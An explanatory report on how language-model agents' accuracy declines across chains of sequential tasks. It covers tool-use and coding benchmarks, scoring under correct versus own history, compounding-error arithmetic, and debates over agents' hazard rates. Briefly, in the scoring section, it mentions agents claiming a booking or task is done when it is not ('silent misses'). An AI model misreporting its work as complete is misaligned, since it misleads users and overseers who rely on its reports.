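# Why the accuracy of language-model agents falls as sequential missions are added

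## Missions, chains and how they are scored

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a user's requests by operating other software. People often give an agent several requests in a row. Researchers have found that an agent that handles a single request well tends to do worse on the third or fourth, and they have measured this decline on tasks ranging from weather queries to software repair. Their figures differ a good deal, partly because they tested different agents and partly because they scored different things.

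### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up a forecast or change a file, it needs a tool, which is ordinary software such as a weather service or file editor. A developer describes the tool and the inputs it accepts to the model. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes what happens in a tool call. The model writes a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs, such as a city and a date. A surrounding program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either makes another call or answers the user.

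That cycle is most of what "agent" means. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its scaffolding together, so the same model can get different scores with different scaffolding.

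### From one request to a chain

A mission is one user request that the agent must complete. The term comes from Tencent's *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. It sorts missions into four types by the response each calls for: one tool, several tools, a plain reply, or a clarifying question followed by a tool call. A chain is a sequence of missions that the same agent receives, and a mission's position is its place in that sequence.

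The following example extends one from *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a companion benchmark. A user planning a weekend first asks for Saturday's weather in New York, which the agent can answer with one call to a weather tool. The second message is "How about traffic, and which of its top attractions are open?" This needs several tools, and the agent has to carry over the city and the day because the message names neither. The third is "Book a table for dinner near the first one." The agent doesn't know the hour or the size of the party, so it should ask before booking. The last message is "Will I need a coat?" The agent can answer this from the first mission's forecast without calling a tool.

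None of the four missions is hard. An agent can still look up the forecast a second time, guess that the table is for two, or book it for the wrong day, but it makes these mistakes only because the missions come in a chain.

Longer chains made up a large minority of use in one sample of coding-agent sessions. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) reports that 33% of the sessions contained at least three user messages, and that users switched between kinds of request within those sessions.

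### Three things called length

Papers on agents use "long" for at least three quantities: the number of steps in a mission, the number of missions in a chain, and the time a skilled person would need for the same work. A step is a single action, such as a tool call. The time a skilled person would need is a common measure of a task's difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. This estimate is for single tasks and doesn't measure how an agent performs when one task follows another.

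Chains with the same number of missions can differ in how many model calls or conversation turns they take. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 missions each. The median chain took GPT-6 Astra 182 model calls and GLM-5.3-Flash 739, about four times as many. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the dialogues each contain four missions and average 5.27 conversation turns.

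Chain length here means the number of missions. This report also discusses steps and human time where they help explain why a mission fails. These measures are easy to confuse because benchmarks use different names for a mission, including "task", "request", "bug", "stage" and "checkpoint". The most confusing case is *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of 69 software tasks with 5 to 15 "steps" each. Each step is a complete engineering request, and many take the agent hours, so each step is a mission and each task is a chain.

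### When a mission counts as correct

Scoring a chain requires deciding first whether each mission in it succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight even if the airline's database contains no reservation.

Benchmarks for everyday tool use mostly check the calls themselves. In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, Yu and colleagues work out every valid order in which an agent could call the necessary tools, then check the agent's calls against that set. Coding benchmarks run tests that the agent never sees. Cuadron and Gupta call a mission a silent miss if the agent submits it as finished but it fails the hidden tests. Neither the user nor the agent gets a warning, so the next mission starts as if the previous one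 had succeeded.

Agents vary from run to run, so evaluators often repeat the same mission, and each attempt is called a trial. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate per trial, which passes three trials out of three only about 42% of the time. A chain differs from repeated trials because it consists of one attempt at each of several missions, and the earlier attempts can affect the later ones.

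### Four scores

*Isolated accuracy* is the share of missions an agent completes when each is given alone. In the usual software benchmarks, as *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes them, the agent starts from a clean copy of a project, receives one bug report, edits the code and has its changes checked by tests written for that bug. Isolated accuracy is harder to measure in conversations, because a request like "How about traffic?" can't be given alone unless somebody rewrites it to include the city and the day. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* has single-mission cases, but they are different missions from the ones later in its chains.

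*Position accuracy* is the share of missions at a given position that the agent completes correctly. It has two forms, which can give very different numbers.

With *correct history*, the evaluator presents the earlier missions as already done correctly, even if the agent would have failed them. *C³-Bench* does this explicitly to stop errors from cascading, and scores only the last mission. Jin and colleagues do the equivalent for code by resetting the project before each bug and applying the developers' own fixes for all the earlier bugs. In software, this comes close to isolated testing, because a clean copy of a project already contains other people's correct earlier work. In conversation, the two methods differ because a correct history still adds text that the agent has to read and use.

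With *own history*, the agent continues from whatever it produced, right or wrong. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which has agents extend their own programs through a series of checkpoints, writes this as

yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

where π is the agent, xᵢ is the i-th request and yᵢ is the workspace (the folder of code) after the agent has dealt with it. The agent begins with an empty workspace, y₀. Because each workspace feeds into the next, a poor choice at one checkpoint becomes the ground for the following one. If an evaluator swapped in a reference solution between checkpoints, that causal link would be gone, and the test would become one of correct history.

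Chains scored on the agent's "own history" can differ in what the agent inherits. Jin and colleagues run one version in which only the changed code carries over, with a new conversation for each bug, and another in which the conversation carries over too. Chains can also differ in whether they continue after a failure. Cuadron and Gupta note that some benchmarks stop at the first failed mission. Scores at later positions then come only from chains with no failures so far, so they are closer to correct-history scores than they appear.

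*Chain success* is the share of whole chains that meet the benchmark's condition. Benchmarks use two conditions. One is that every mission was correct when the agent attempted it. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, for example, Yu and colleagues count a session as successful only if all four missions are correct. The other is that everything works at the end. *FeatureArc* (2026), in which an agent builds one software feature in stages, has separate tests that check the complete feature in the final workspace.

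If an agent gets the second mission wrong but fixes it during the fourth, the second mission passes only when scored at the end of the chain. If the agent gets it right but breaks it during the fourth, it passes only when scored right after the attempt. Cuadron and Gupta report a score for the final state and a stricter score that also requires every mission to pass when attempted and no passing test to break at any point. Averaged over their ten agents, the final-state score is 51% and the strict score is 39%. A reader who compares one benchmark's final-state score with another's strict score could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference between agents.

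### One agent, five numbers

To illustrate the differences, suppose an agent builds ten household budgets in spreadsheets, each through a chain of four missions. When it continues from its own work, its results are as follows.

| Chain | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Mission 4 | Works at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | yes, mission 4 mended the error |
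| C and D | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| E and F | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| G to J | right | right | right | right | yes |

The agent is right at the fourth position in seven of the ten chains, so its position accuracy with own history is 70% there. Only chains G, H, I and J have every mission right at the time it was attempted, so chain success is 40%. Chain B also works at the end, so chain success is 50% under the final-state condition.

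Suppose the evaluator runs the same forty missions twice more. In the first run, each mission arrives alone, with a complete request and a clean spreadsheet, and the agent gets nine out of ten right at every position, for an isolated accuracy of 90%. In the second, the earlier missions are present and correctly completed, and the agent gets eight of the ten fourth missions right, or 80%. The same agent now has accurate scores of 90, 80, 70, 50 and 40%.

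The differences between these scores are more informative than the scores themselves. At the fourth position, a longer history lowers accuracy from 90 to 80% even when it contains no errors. The agent's own earlier output lowers it further, to 70%. Both comparisons are fair because they use the same missions. Comparing the first position with the fourth in a single run is weaker evidence, because the missions at the fourth position are different and may be harder.

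The remaining drop, from position accuracy to chain success, occurs largely because one miss fails the whole chain. In the earlier run, the agent got nine out of ten missions right at every position. If its four misses fall in four different chains, nine chains are still perfect after one mission, eight after two, seven after three and six after four. Chain success then falls from 90 to 60%, even though no mission is harder than the one before it. If all four misses fall in the same chain, chain success stays at 90% throughout.

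In general, if mᵢ is the share of missions missed at position i, the share of four-mission chains with every mission right satisfies

1 − (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄) ≤ chain success ≤ 1 − (the largest mᵢ)

and where it lands between those limits depends on how far the misses bunch together. (When the sum exceeds 1, the lower limit is just zero.) A falling chain score is therefore compatible with an agent that is exactly as good at its fourth mission as at its first. Jin and colleagues call chain accuracy the less diagnostic measure for a related reason, namely that one missed bug fails the whole chain, and they report accuracy by position as well.

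### Two reasons for stopping at four missions

Chains in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* have at most four missions, and Yu and colleagues give two reasons for this limit in their limitations section. First, they wanted the benchmark to contain every possible sequence of mission types, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of missions, as do the size of the test set and the labour of building it. Second, accuracy was already falling swiftly as missions were added, so they concluded that there was "no immediate need" to test longer chains.

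The argument from combinations is about the work of building the data, and it holds only if the aim is to cover every sequence. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu et al.), written a year later by largely the same team, also keeps to four missions per dialogue. It explains that maintaining data quality while covering all the transitions between types limits how long a dialogue can be. The argument from accuracy is about agents, and it is less obvious than it sounds. A steep early fall could equally be a reason to test longer dialogues, since it doesn't show whether accuracy then levels off or keeps dropping. The argument also depends on which score is falling and under which kind of history.

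Both reasons can be tested. Designers have since built chains of five, fifteen and twenty missions without enumerating every possible sequence, and several of them compared agents given a correct history with agents given their own history on the same missions. The first result to consider is the fall in accuracy that Yu and colleagues saw between the first mission and the fourth.

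## How accuracy falls from the first to the fourth mission

The better models of 2024 and 2025 complete about 70% of first missions and about 40% of fourth missions in dialogues written by a team at Tencent. Half of that drop occurs at the second mission. The agents start every mission from a correct history, so accumulated error causes none of the drop. The figures come from three papers, *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (April 2025), *C³-Bench* (May 2025) and *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (April 2026), which appear to be based on a single set of dialogues.

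### Matching tool calls against every valid order

*Multi-Mission Tool Bench* has 1,024 entries, 256 each with one, two, three and four missions. Yu and colleagues tested 24 models on them. To write the dialogues, they had a language model play five roles, including the user, the assistant and the tools, and then selected and corrected its drafts by hand. During testing, agents read tool results that the team prepared in advance instead of contacting real services, such as a weather service.

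Yu and colleagues illustrate their check against every valid order of calls with a user who wants a slide presentation about the year's most popular film. The agent has four tools. One creates an empty presentation, one fetches a ranking of popular films, one looks up the details of a film, and one turns those details into slides. The lookup needs the ranking, and the slide tool needs both the presentation and the details. Calls that don't depend on each other can go out together. That leaves five valid paths:

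1. create, rank, look up, make slides
2. rank, create, look up, make slides
3. rank, look up, create, make slides
4. rank, create and look up together, make slides
5. create and rank together, look up, make slides

The scoring program stores these paths as a tree and, after each call, removes those that no longer match. If the agent fetches the ranking first, paths 1 and 5 are removed. If it then creates the presentation, only path 2 is left. The agent passes if it then looks up the details and makes the slides, in that order, even though path 2 takes four steps and paths 4 and 5 take three. Efficiency is a separate score, the share of missions the agent completes by a shortest path. If the agent tries to make the slides immediately after fetching the ranking, no path matches and the mission fails at that call.

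The method accepts any valid order of calls but no other deviation, so a single call outside the tree fails the mission, even if the user might still have got the right answer.

### Every mission starts from a correct history

In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, the correct history consists of the tool results and assistant replies from the drafting stage, which Yu and colleagues supply after correcting them.

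*C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does the same. Mistakes left over from the agent's own earlier work, such as a wrong booking or a missed city, therefore don't explain why the third mission is harder in these tests. Accuracy would probably be lower in real use, where the agent's mistakes carry over into later missions.

*C³-Bench* also has two versions of this history. In one, the agent sees only the earlier requests and the final replies, which is how some products save space. In the other, it also sees the tool calls behind those replies and what the tools returned. Accuracy falls by different amounts in the two versions.

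### Three papers, one dataset

The third paper presents WildToolBench, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues describe as 256 dialogues of four missions each, whereas the earlier papers describe 1,024 entries of varying length. Both descriptions give 1,024 missions to score, and the results indicate that they are the same missions.

All 19 models listed in the appendix to *C³-Bench* reappear in WildToolBench with the same accuracy at all four positions, to the hundredth of a percentage point. (One row in the earlier list has the wrong model name, but its numbers match.) For instance, Watt-8B scores 68.75, 47.27, 39.06 and 35.55% in both papers, and Hammer2.1-7B scores 61.72, 46.88, 40.63 and 38.28%. Rerunning the same test would not produce 76 matching numbers, because scores vary between runs. In *C³-Bench*, the two versions of an entry with one mission are the same test, since there is no history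 to show, yet their scores differ by up to 3.1 points. WildToolBench therefore seems to reuse the earlier results for these models, as well as the earlier missions.

The match also explains why the descriptions differ. If the team cut each of the 256 dialogues after its first, second, third and fourth mission, it would have exactly 1,024 entries, 256 of each length, and the shorter entries would be the openings of the longer ones.

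The link to *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* is less direct because Yu and colleagues published its accuracy by number of missions only as a chart. But its scores by mission type for Mistral-Large and Doubao-1.5-pro exactly match those in *C³-Bench*. Both papers also give the same breakdown of errors for 14 models, in which most failures come from choosing the wrong tool rather than giving the right tool the wrong inputs (76% of errors for GPT-4o and 83% for o1). Some other scores, including GPT-4o's, differ by a few points, so the team evidently ran those models again.

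In *C³-Bench*, Yu and colleagues report that the share of correct data rose from 62% to 78%, 86%, 94% and finally 100% over successive rounds of review. The WildToolBench paper gives the same five percentages.

These papers should therefore count as one body of evidence. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and a flaw in the missions or the reference answers would affect all three. WildToolBench must also use correct history, because its scores are those of the *C³-Bench* version in which the agent sees the earlier tool calls.

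### The shape of the fall

WildToolBench covers the most models, 57. The table shows the percentage of missions completed correctly at each position for seven of them, and the average for the 16 models in the paper's main results. The last column shows chain success.

| Model | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Mission 4 | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Thinking | 78.13 | 63.67 | 51.95 | 50.39 | 14.45 |
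| o1 | 69.53 | 60.94 | 55.86 | 48.83 | 12.11 |
| GPT-4o | 72.66 | 55.08 | 46.09 | 45.70 | 11.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.39 | 53.91 | 41.02 | 40.23 | 9.38 |
| GPT-5 | 62.11 | 50.00 | 45.31 | 39.06 | 5.86 |
| Watt-8B (specialised) | 68.75 | 47.27 | 39.06 | 35.55 | 4.69 |
| Hammer2.1-7B (specialised) | 61.72 | 46.88 | 40.63 | 38.28 | 4.69 |
| Average of 16 models | 69.1 | 55.0 | 47.1 | 41.9 | 9.7 |

On average, accuracy drops by 14 points at the second mission, 8 at the third and 5 at the fourth. For 50 of the 57 models, accuracy falls most at the second mission. GPT-4.1's accuracy falls equally at the second and third, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's falls most at the third. The other five exceptions are small models with at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they score poorly from the start.

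The curve then flattens on average, but this pattern is less certain because it varies by model. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changes at the end, with 118 of the 256 third missions right and 117 of the fourth. But six of the 16 main models lose more accuracy between the third and fourth missions than between the second and third. These six are not all weak models, since they include o1, GPT-5, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

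With 256 missions at each position, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so the bend in any one model's curve is weak evidence. GPT-4o's drop of nearly 18 points at the second mission is far outside that range, but the difference between a final drop of 0.4 points and one of 7 is harder to distinguish from noise. Averaging over many models helps only to a limited extent, because they all took the same missions. If the fourth missions happened to be slightly harder, every model's curve would bend in the same direction. Four positions are also too few to establish the curve's shape.

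Later positions do not appear to contain more missions of the difficult types, which counts against mission type as an explanation for the fall. The models are much worse at missions that need several tools or a clarifying question than at plain replies. Hammer2.1-1.5B, a weak model, gets 96% of the plain-reply missions right and less than 5% of every other type, apparently because it answers nearly everything in plain text. Its accuracy is 26.17, 26.17, 26.56 and 24.61% across the four positions, about what it would score if a quarter of the missions at every position called for a plain reply. The design would also produce that share, since the team set out to cover all sequences of the four types evenly.

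A change in the requests themselves better explains the size of the first drop. The first mission in a dialogue is complete in itself, but the team made sure that every later one leaves something out. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a draft dialogue asked about the weather in Beijing and then "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The annotators changed the second request to "How about Shanghai?" Because the second mission is both later and incomplete, the position scores alone can't separate the two effects.

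In the last column, GPT-4o gets all four missions right in 30 of the 256 dialogues (11.7%), somewhat more than the 8.4% that multiplying its four accuracies would give. Chain success is easier here than usual because each mission starts from a correct history, but no model reaches 15%.

Strict matching may partly explain such low accuracy. GPT-5 scores below the older GPT-4o at all four positions. According to Yu and colleagues, redundant tool calls make up 32% of GPT-5's errors and 15% of GPT-4o's. An agent that looks something up again to be safe can fail a mission even if its user would have been happy with the result. The differences between positions are more reliable than the accuracy levels because the same rules apply at every position, though an agent with a longer history also has more earlier results that it could needlessly look up again.

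### What "10.1% per task" means

*C³-Bench* (Yu et al.) reports that each added task lowers accuracy by 10.1% on average across all models. The paper doesn't give a formula, but the results for 19 models in its appendix allow a reconstruction. Here is the average accuracy of those models at each position, under both versions of the history.

| What the agent sees of earlier missions | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Mission 4 |
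|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and final replies only | 59.8 | 43.1 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Tool calls and their results as well | 59.8 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 37.2 |

The 10.1% figure comes from the test that hides earlier tool calls, so it belongs to the first row. Accuracy in that row falls by 27.4 percentage points from the first mission to the fourth, an average of 9.1 points for each of the three added missions. The two averages may differ slightly because the paper's main analysis covers 31 models and its full results cover 49.

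The 10.1% is most likely the average loss in percentage points per mission from the first mission to the fourth, because other readings fit much worse. If it were a relative loss, each score would be about 90% of the one before it, but in the first row each is on average only about 82% of the one before. If the average started from the second mission, the loss would be 5.4 points per mission.

Accuracy falls unevenly, which the average doesn't show. In the first row, it drops 16.6 points with the second mission, 6.7 with the third and 4.1 with the fourth. The data don't support a prediction of zero accuracy by the eighth mission, which is what subtracting 10.1 points for each further mission would give.

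The second row shows that part of the fall depends on whether the agent can see the earlier tool calls. When it can, the same models lose 7.5 points per added mission instead of 9.1, and they score about five points higher at the second, third and fourth positions. The Mistral-Large and Doubao-1.5-pro scores that link *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* to *C³-Bench* match the version with replies only. The swift decline that Yu and colleagues cited in April 2025 for stopping at four missions was therefore probably measured without the earlier tool calls, which made it steeper.

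### Do specialised models fall faster?

Specialised models such as Watt-8B and Hammer2.1-7B have had further training in calling tools. In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, Yu and colleagues report that such models match strong general models on single missions but decline rapidly as missions are added. They based this on seven models, three of them specialised, and offered no explanation. *C³-Bench*, also by Yu and colleagues, repeats the finding with more models. It reports the sharpest drop for specialised models, followed by general models that answer without a long reasoning stage.

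The WildToolBench scores give only modest support to the reported pattern that specialised models lose more accuracy than general ones. Among the 16 main models, the 12 general ones average 69.9% on the first mission and 43.3% on the fourth, a fall of 26.6 points. The four specialised ones fall from 66.7% to 37.6%, or 29.1 points. The difference between the two falls is only 2.5 points, and the groups overlap heavily. Hammer2.1-7B, a specialised model, falls by 23.4 points, which is less than the general average. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, has the largest fall of the 16, at 35.2 points.

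Size may account for much of what remains. Three of the four specialised models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while most of the general models they compete with are far larger. A fairer comparison is with general models of the same size, and WildToolBench includes several:

| Model | Kind | Mission 1 | Mission 4 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt-8B | specialised | 68.75 | 35.55 | 33.2 |
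| ToolACE2-8B | specialised | 72.27 | 39.84 | 32.4 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | specialised | 61.72 | 38.28 | 23.4 |
| xLAM-2-8B | specialised | 52.73 | 33.98 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | general | 73.05 | 40.23 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | general | 64.06 | 33.20 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | general | 66.02 | 38.67 | 27.4 |

These results give no evidence that specialised training makes the fall in accuracy worse. If anything, accuracy drops more for models that start higher, whether or not they had specialised training.

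The claim that specialised models lose accuracy faster has more support when the agent is given only the earlier requests and replies. In that version of *C³-Bench*, the specialised models Watt-8B and xLAM-2-32B lose 38.3 and 40.6 points between the first and fourth missions, compared with 35.2 for GPT-4o and 28.5 for o1. But Mistral-Large, a general model, also loses 40.6. These results suggest that some specialised models lose accuracy unusually fast without a record of how the earlier missions were done, but they don't show that this is true of specialised models in general.

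### Newer models on the same test

All the position scores above are from 2024 and 2025 models. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, the o1 version from December 2024, and GPT-5 from August 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the absolute scores in these tables are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

The decline might also have become less steep, though the models in this set don't suggest that. Claude-4-Sonnet, for example, beats its predecessor, Claude-3.7-Sonnet, by 10.5 points on the first mission (71.1% to 60.6%), but by only 1.6 points on the fourth, which is within the noise.

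Tencent's later description of its own model, *Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct* (2025), lists *C³-Bench* scores of 63.5% for that model and 58.8% for o1. A month later, Tencent (2025) reported scores for four smaller Hunyuan models: 45.3% with 0.5 billion parameters, 54.6% with 1.8 billion, 64.3% with 4 billion and 68.5% with 7 billion.

These scores are comparable to the WildToolBench averages over all four positions, since the 58.8% for o1 equals its average there. The best score in the *C³-Bench* paper, 55.3%, is an average that leaves out the first missions, so it doesn't suit this comparison. Gemini-2.0-Thinking has the highest four-position average in the WildToolBench paper, 61.0%, and a Hunyuan model with 7 billion parameters would still score more than seven points higher.

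That lead may come partly from how the test was made. Tencent made both the benchmark and the models, and in *C³-Bench* Yu and colleagues used Hunyuan models to draft the users' requests and the tool calls that experts then corrected. A model from the same family might match the reference answers more easily. Tencent also reports only overall scores, so an average of 68.5% could come from a model that scores 68.5% at every position, or from one that scores 95% on first missions, 70% on second, 58% on third and 51% on fourth.

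## How small error rates multiply over a chain

GPT-4o completes 46% of the fourth missions in Tencent's dialogues, but it completes all four missions in only 12% of the dialogues. Most of the gap is arithmetic. A chain fails if any mission in it fails, so even a small, steady error rate leaves few perfect chains once there are enough missions. The same arithmetic underlies both the idea that AI agents have a "half-life" and a method that let a small model take more than a million steps without an error.

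### The formula for a perfect chain

Suppose an agent gets each mission right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and never repairs a mission it got wrong. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

chain success after n missions = pⁿ

The horizon length H is the number of missions at which chain success falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

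H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states this as a proposition about the steps of a task, with H rounded up to a whole number. The algebra is the same for missions. The proposition assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made an argument with similar assumptions in 2023. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun argued that if each token has a fixed chance of taking the answer off course, the chance that the answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with its length.

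The table gives chain success for three levels of accuracy, and the horizon length for s = 50%.

| Accuracy per mission | 4 missions | 10 missions | 20 missions | Horizon length (missions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 69.0 |

Raising accuracy from 90 to 95% roughly doubles the 50% horizon, and raising it from 95 to 99% multiplies it by about five. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. One extra point of accuracy lengthens the horizon from 34 missions to 69 for an agent at 98%, but only from 1 to 1.03 for an agent at 50%.

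Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that scores on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For the horizon to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points and the last requires only 2, so accuracy seems to level off even while the horizon keeps doubling.

Mistakes in the test shorten the measured horizon as much as the agent's own mistakes do. If 2% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a flawless agent will appear to have a horizon of 34 missions.

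### Splitting the four-mission scores

The formula can separate the effects that produce a low chain score. The table applies it to Yu and colleagues' WildToolBench results, in percent. The first column of numbers is first-mission accuracy to the fourth power, which assumes that the agent stays as accurate as it was on the first mission. The second column is the product of the accuracies at the four positions, which includes the decline at later positions.

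| Model | First-mission accuracy, four times over | Product of the four position accuracies | Observed chain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| o1 | 23.4 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Average of 16 models | 23.5 | 7.7 | 9.7 |

GPT-4o gets 72.7% of first missions right. If it kept that accuracy for three more missions, multiplication alone would reduce chain success to 27.9%, a factor of 2.6. Its accuracy also falls at later positions, which reduces chain success by a further factor of 3.3. Multiplication has the larger effect for o1, reducing its score by a factor of about 3. Its accuracy declines less than GPT-4o's, and that decline reduces the score by a factor of 2.

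The product would be exactly right if misses at different positions were independent, and it is close to the observed results. For o1, it predicts about 30 perfect dialogues out of 256, and there were 31. For GPT-4o, it is off by 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points.

Results should be nearly independent here, because with a correct history a failure on one mission cannot affect later ones. Features that the missions in a dialogue share, such as a confusing set of tools, can still link the results. Shared difficulty would concentrate failures in fewer dialogues and raise chain success. There is some evidence of this. All the models except ToolACE2-8B, 15 of 16, score above their product, but they were all tested on the same 256 dialogues, so their results are not independent of one another. With own history, errors carry over, so there is no reason to expect independence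 between missions.

The position accuracies also show that p isn't constant, even with a correct history. Sinha and colleagues assume a constant p only for the derivation, and their experiments contradict that assumption.

### Uneven difficulty flattens the curve

Real chains differ in difficulty, so the formula underestimates chain success when it uses average accuracy. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake in half of its chains, which are easy, and gets each mission right 90% of the time in the other half. Its average accuracy is 95%, for which the formula gives 36% chain success after 20 missions. The true figure is 56%, because the agent completes all of the easy chains and 12% of the hard ones without a mistake.

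The combined curve can also make the agent seem to grow more reliable along the chain, although its accuracy is constant within every chain. At the first mission, 5% of all chains go wrong. By the twentieth, most of the hard chains have failed and dropped out of the count, so 88% of the chains that are still perfect are easy ones. Only about 1.2% of the still-perfect chains go wrong at that mission. A benchmark that stops each chain at its first failure would show accuracy at each position rising from 95% to nearly 99%.

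Uneven difficulty flattens the curve only when some whole chains are harder than others. If every chain contained ten easy missions and ten hard ones, chain success would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, almost the same as the 36% calculated from the average.

### The half-life of an agent

The best-known measurements of how agents perform on longer work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They measure length in human time instead of the number of missions used in the formula. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues gave agents tasks that people had also done or whose length experts had estimated. For each agent, they fitted a curve of the probability of success against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

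The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of these curves. An agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, calls that chance the hazard. With a constant hazard, the chance of success on a task of length t is

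success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is pⁿ in continuous form, and h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) of the 50% horizon, or about a third. In METR's data, the two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. This suggests that success rates fall faster than the model predicts on short tasks, and more slowly on long ones.

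Ord changed his mind the following year. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relies on a fit with the Weibull curve, which has an extra number, k, for how the hazard changes:

success = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life after all, and that an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

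As with the mixture of easy and hard chains, a set of tasks with different constant hazards produces a combined curve that flattens, which Ord had noted in a footnote to the first paper. The flattening therefore may not mean that the hazard falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, and so could METR's own type of curve when it is shallow enough. In simulated data where every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others, the Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, close to the value Ord took as evidence of a falling hazard.

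Task difficulty is uneven in METR's data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been equally likely to succeed or fail, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

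Repeated runs of this kind can also get around this problem, as Zhao works out in detail. If an agent completes a task that takes a person an hour 80% of the time, two separate runs both succeed 64% of the time. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so the agent also has a 64% chance of completing a two-hour version in a single run. If the hazard rises during a task, success drops to 64% before the two-hour mark, and if the hazard falls, it drops to 64% later. This relation holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it still holds when they are averaged together. An analyst can therefore plot how often two runs both succeed and measure how far that curve lies from the single-run curve. The hazard is constant if the distance is exactly one doubling of task length, falling if the distance is longer, and rising if it is shorter.

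Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the intervals lay entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times to guard against faults that affect a whole batch. The results from the second release are less clear. Zhao could make the same comparison for five strong models, and three had intervals entirely on the rising side. When Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, none of the ten strong models did.

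These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. A rising hazard could mean either that errors build up during a task or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart, but each of METR's tasks comes in only one length.

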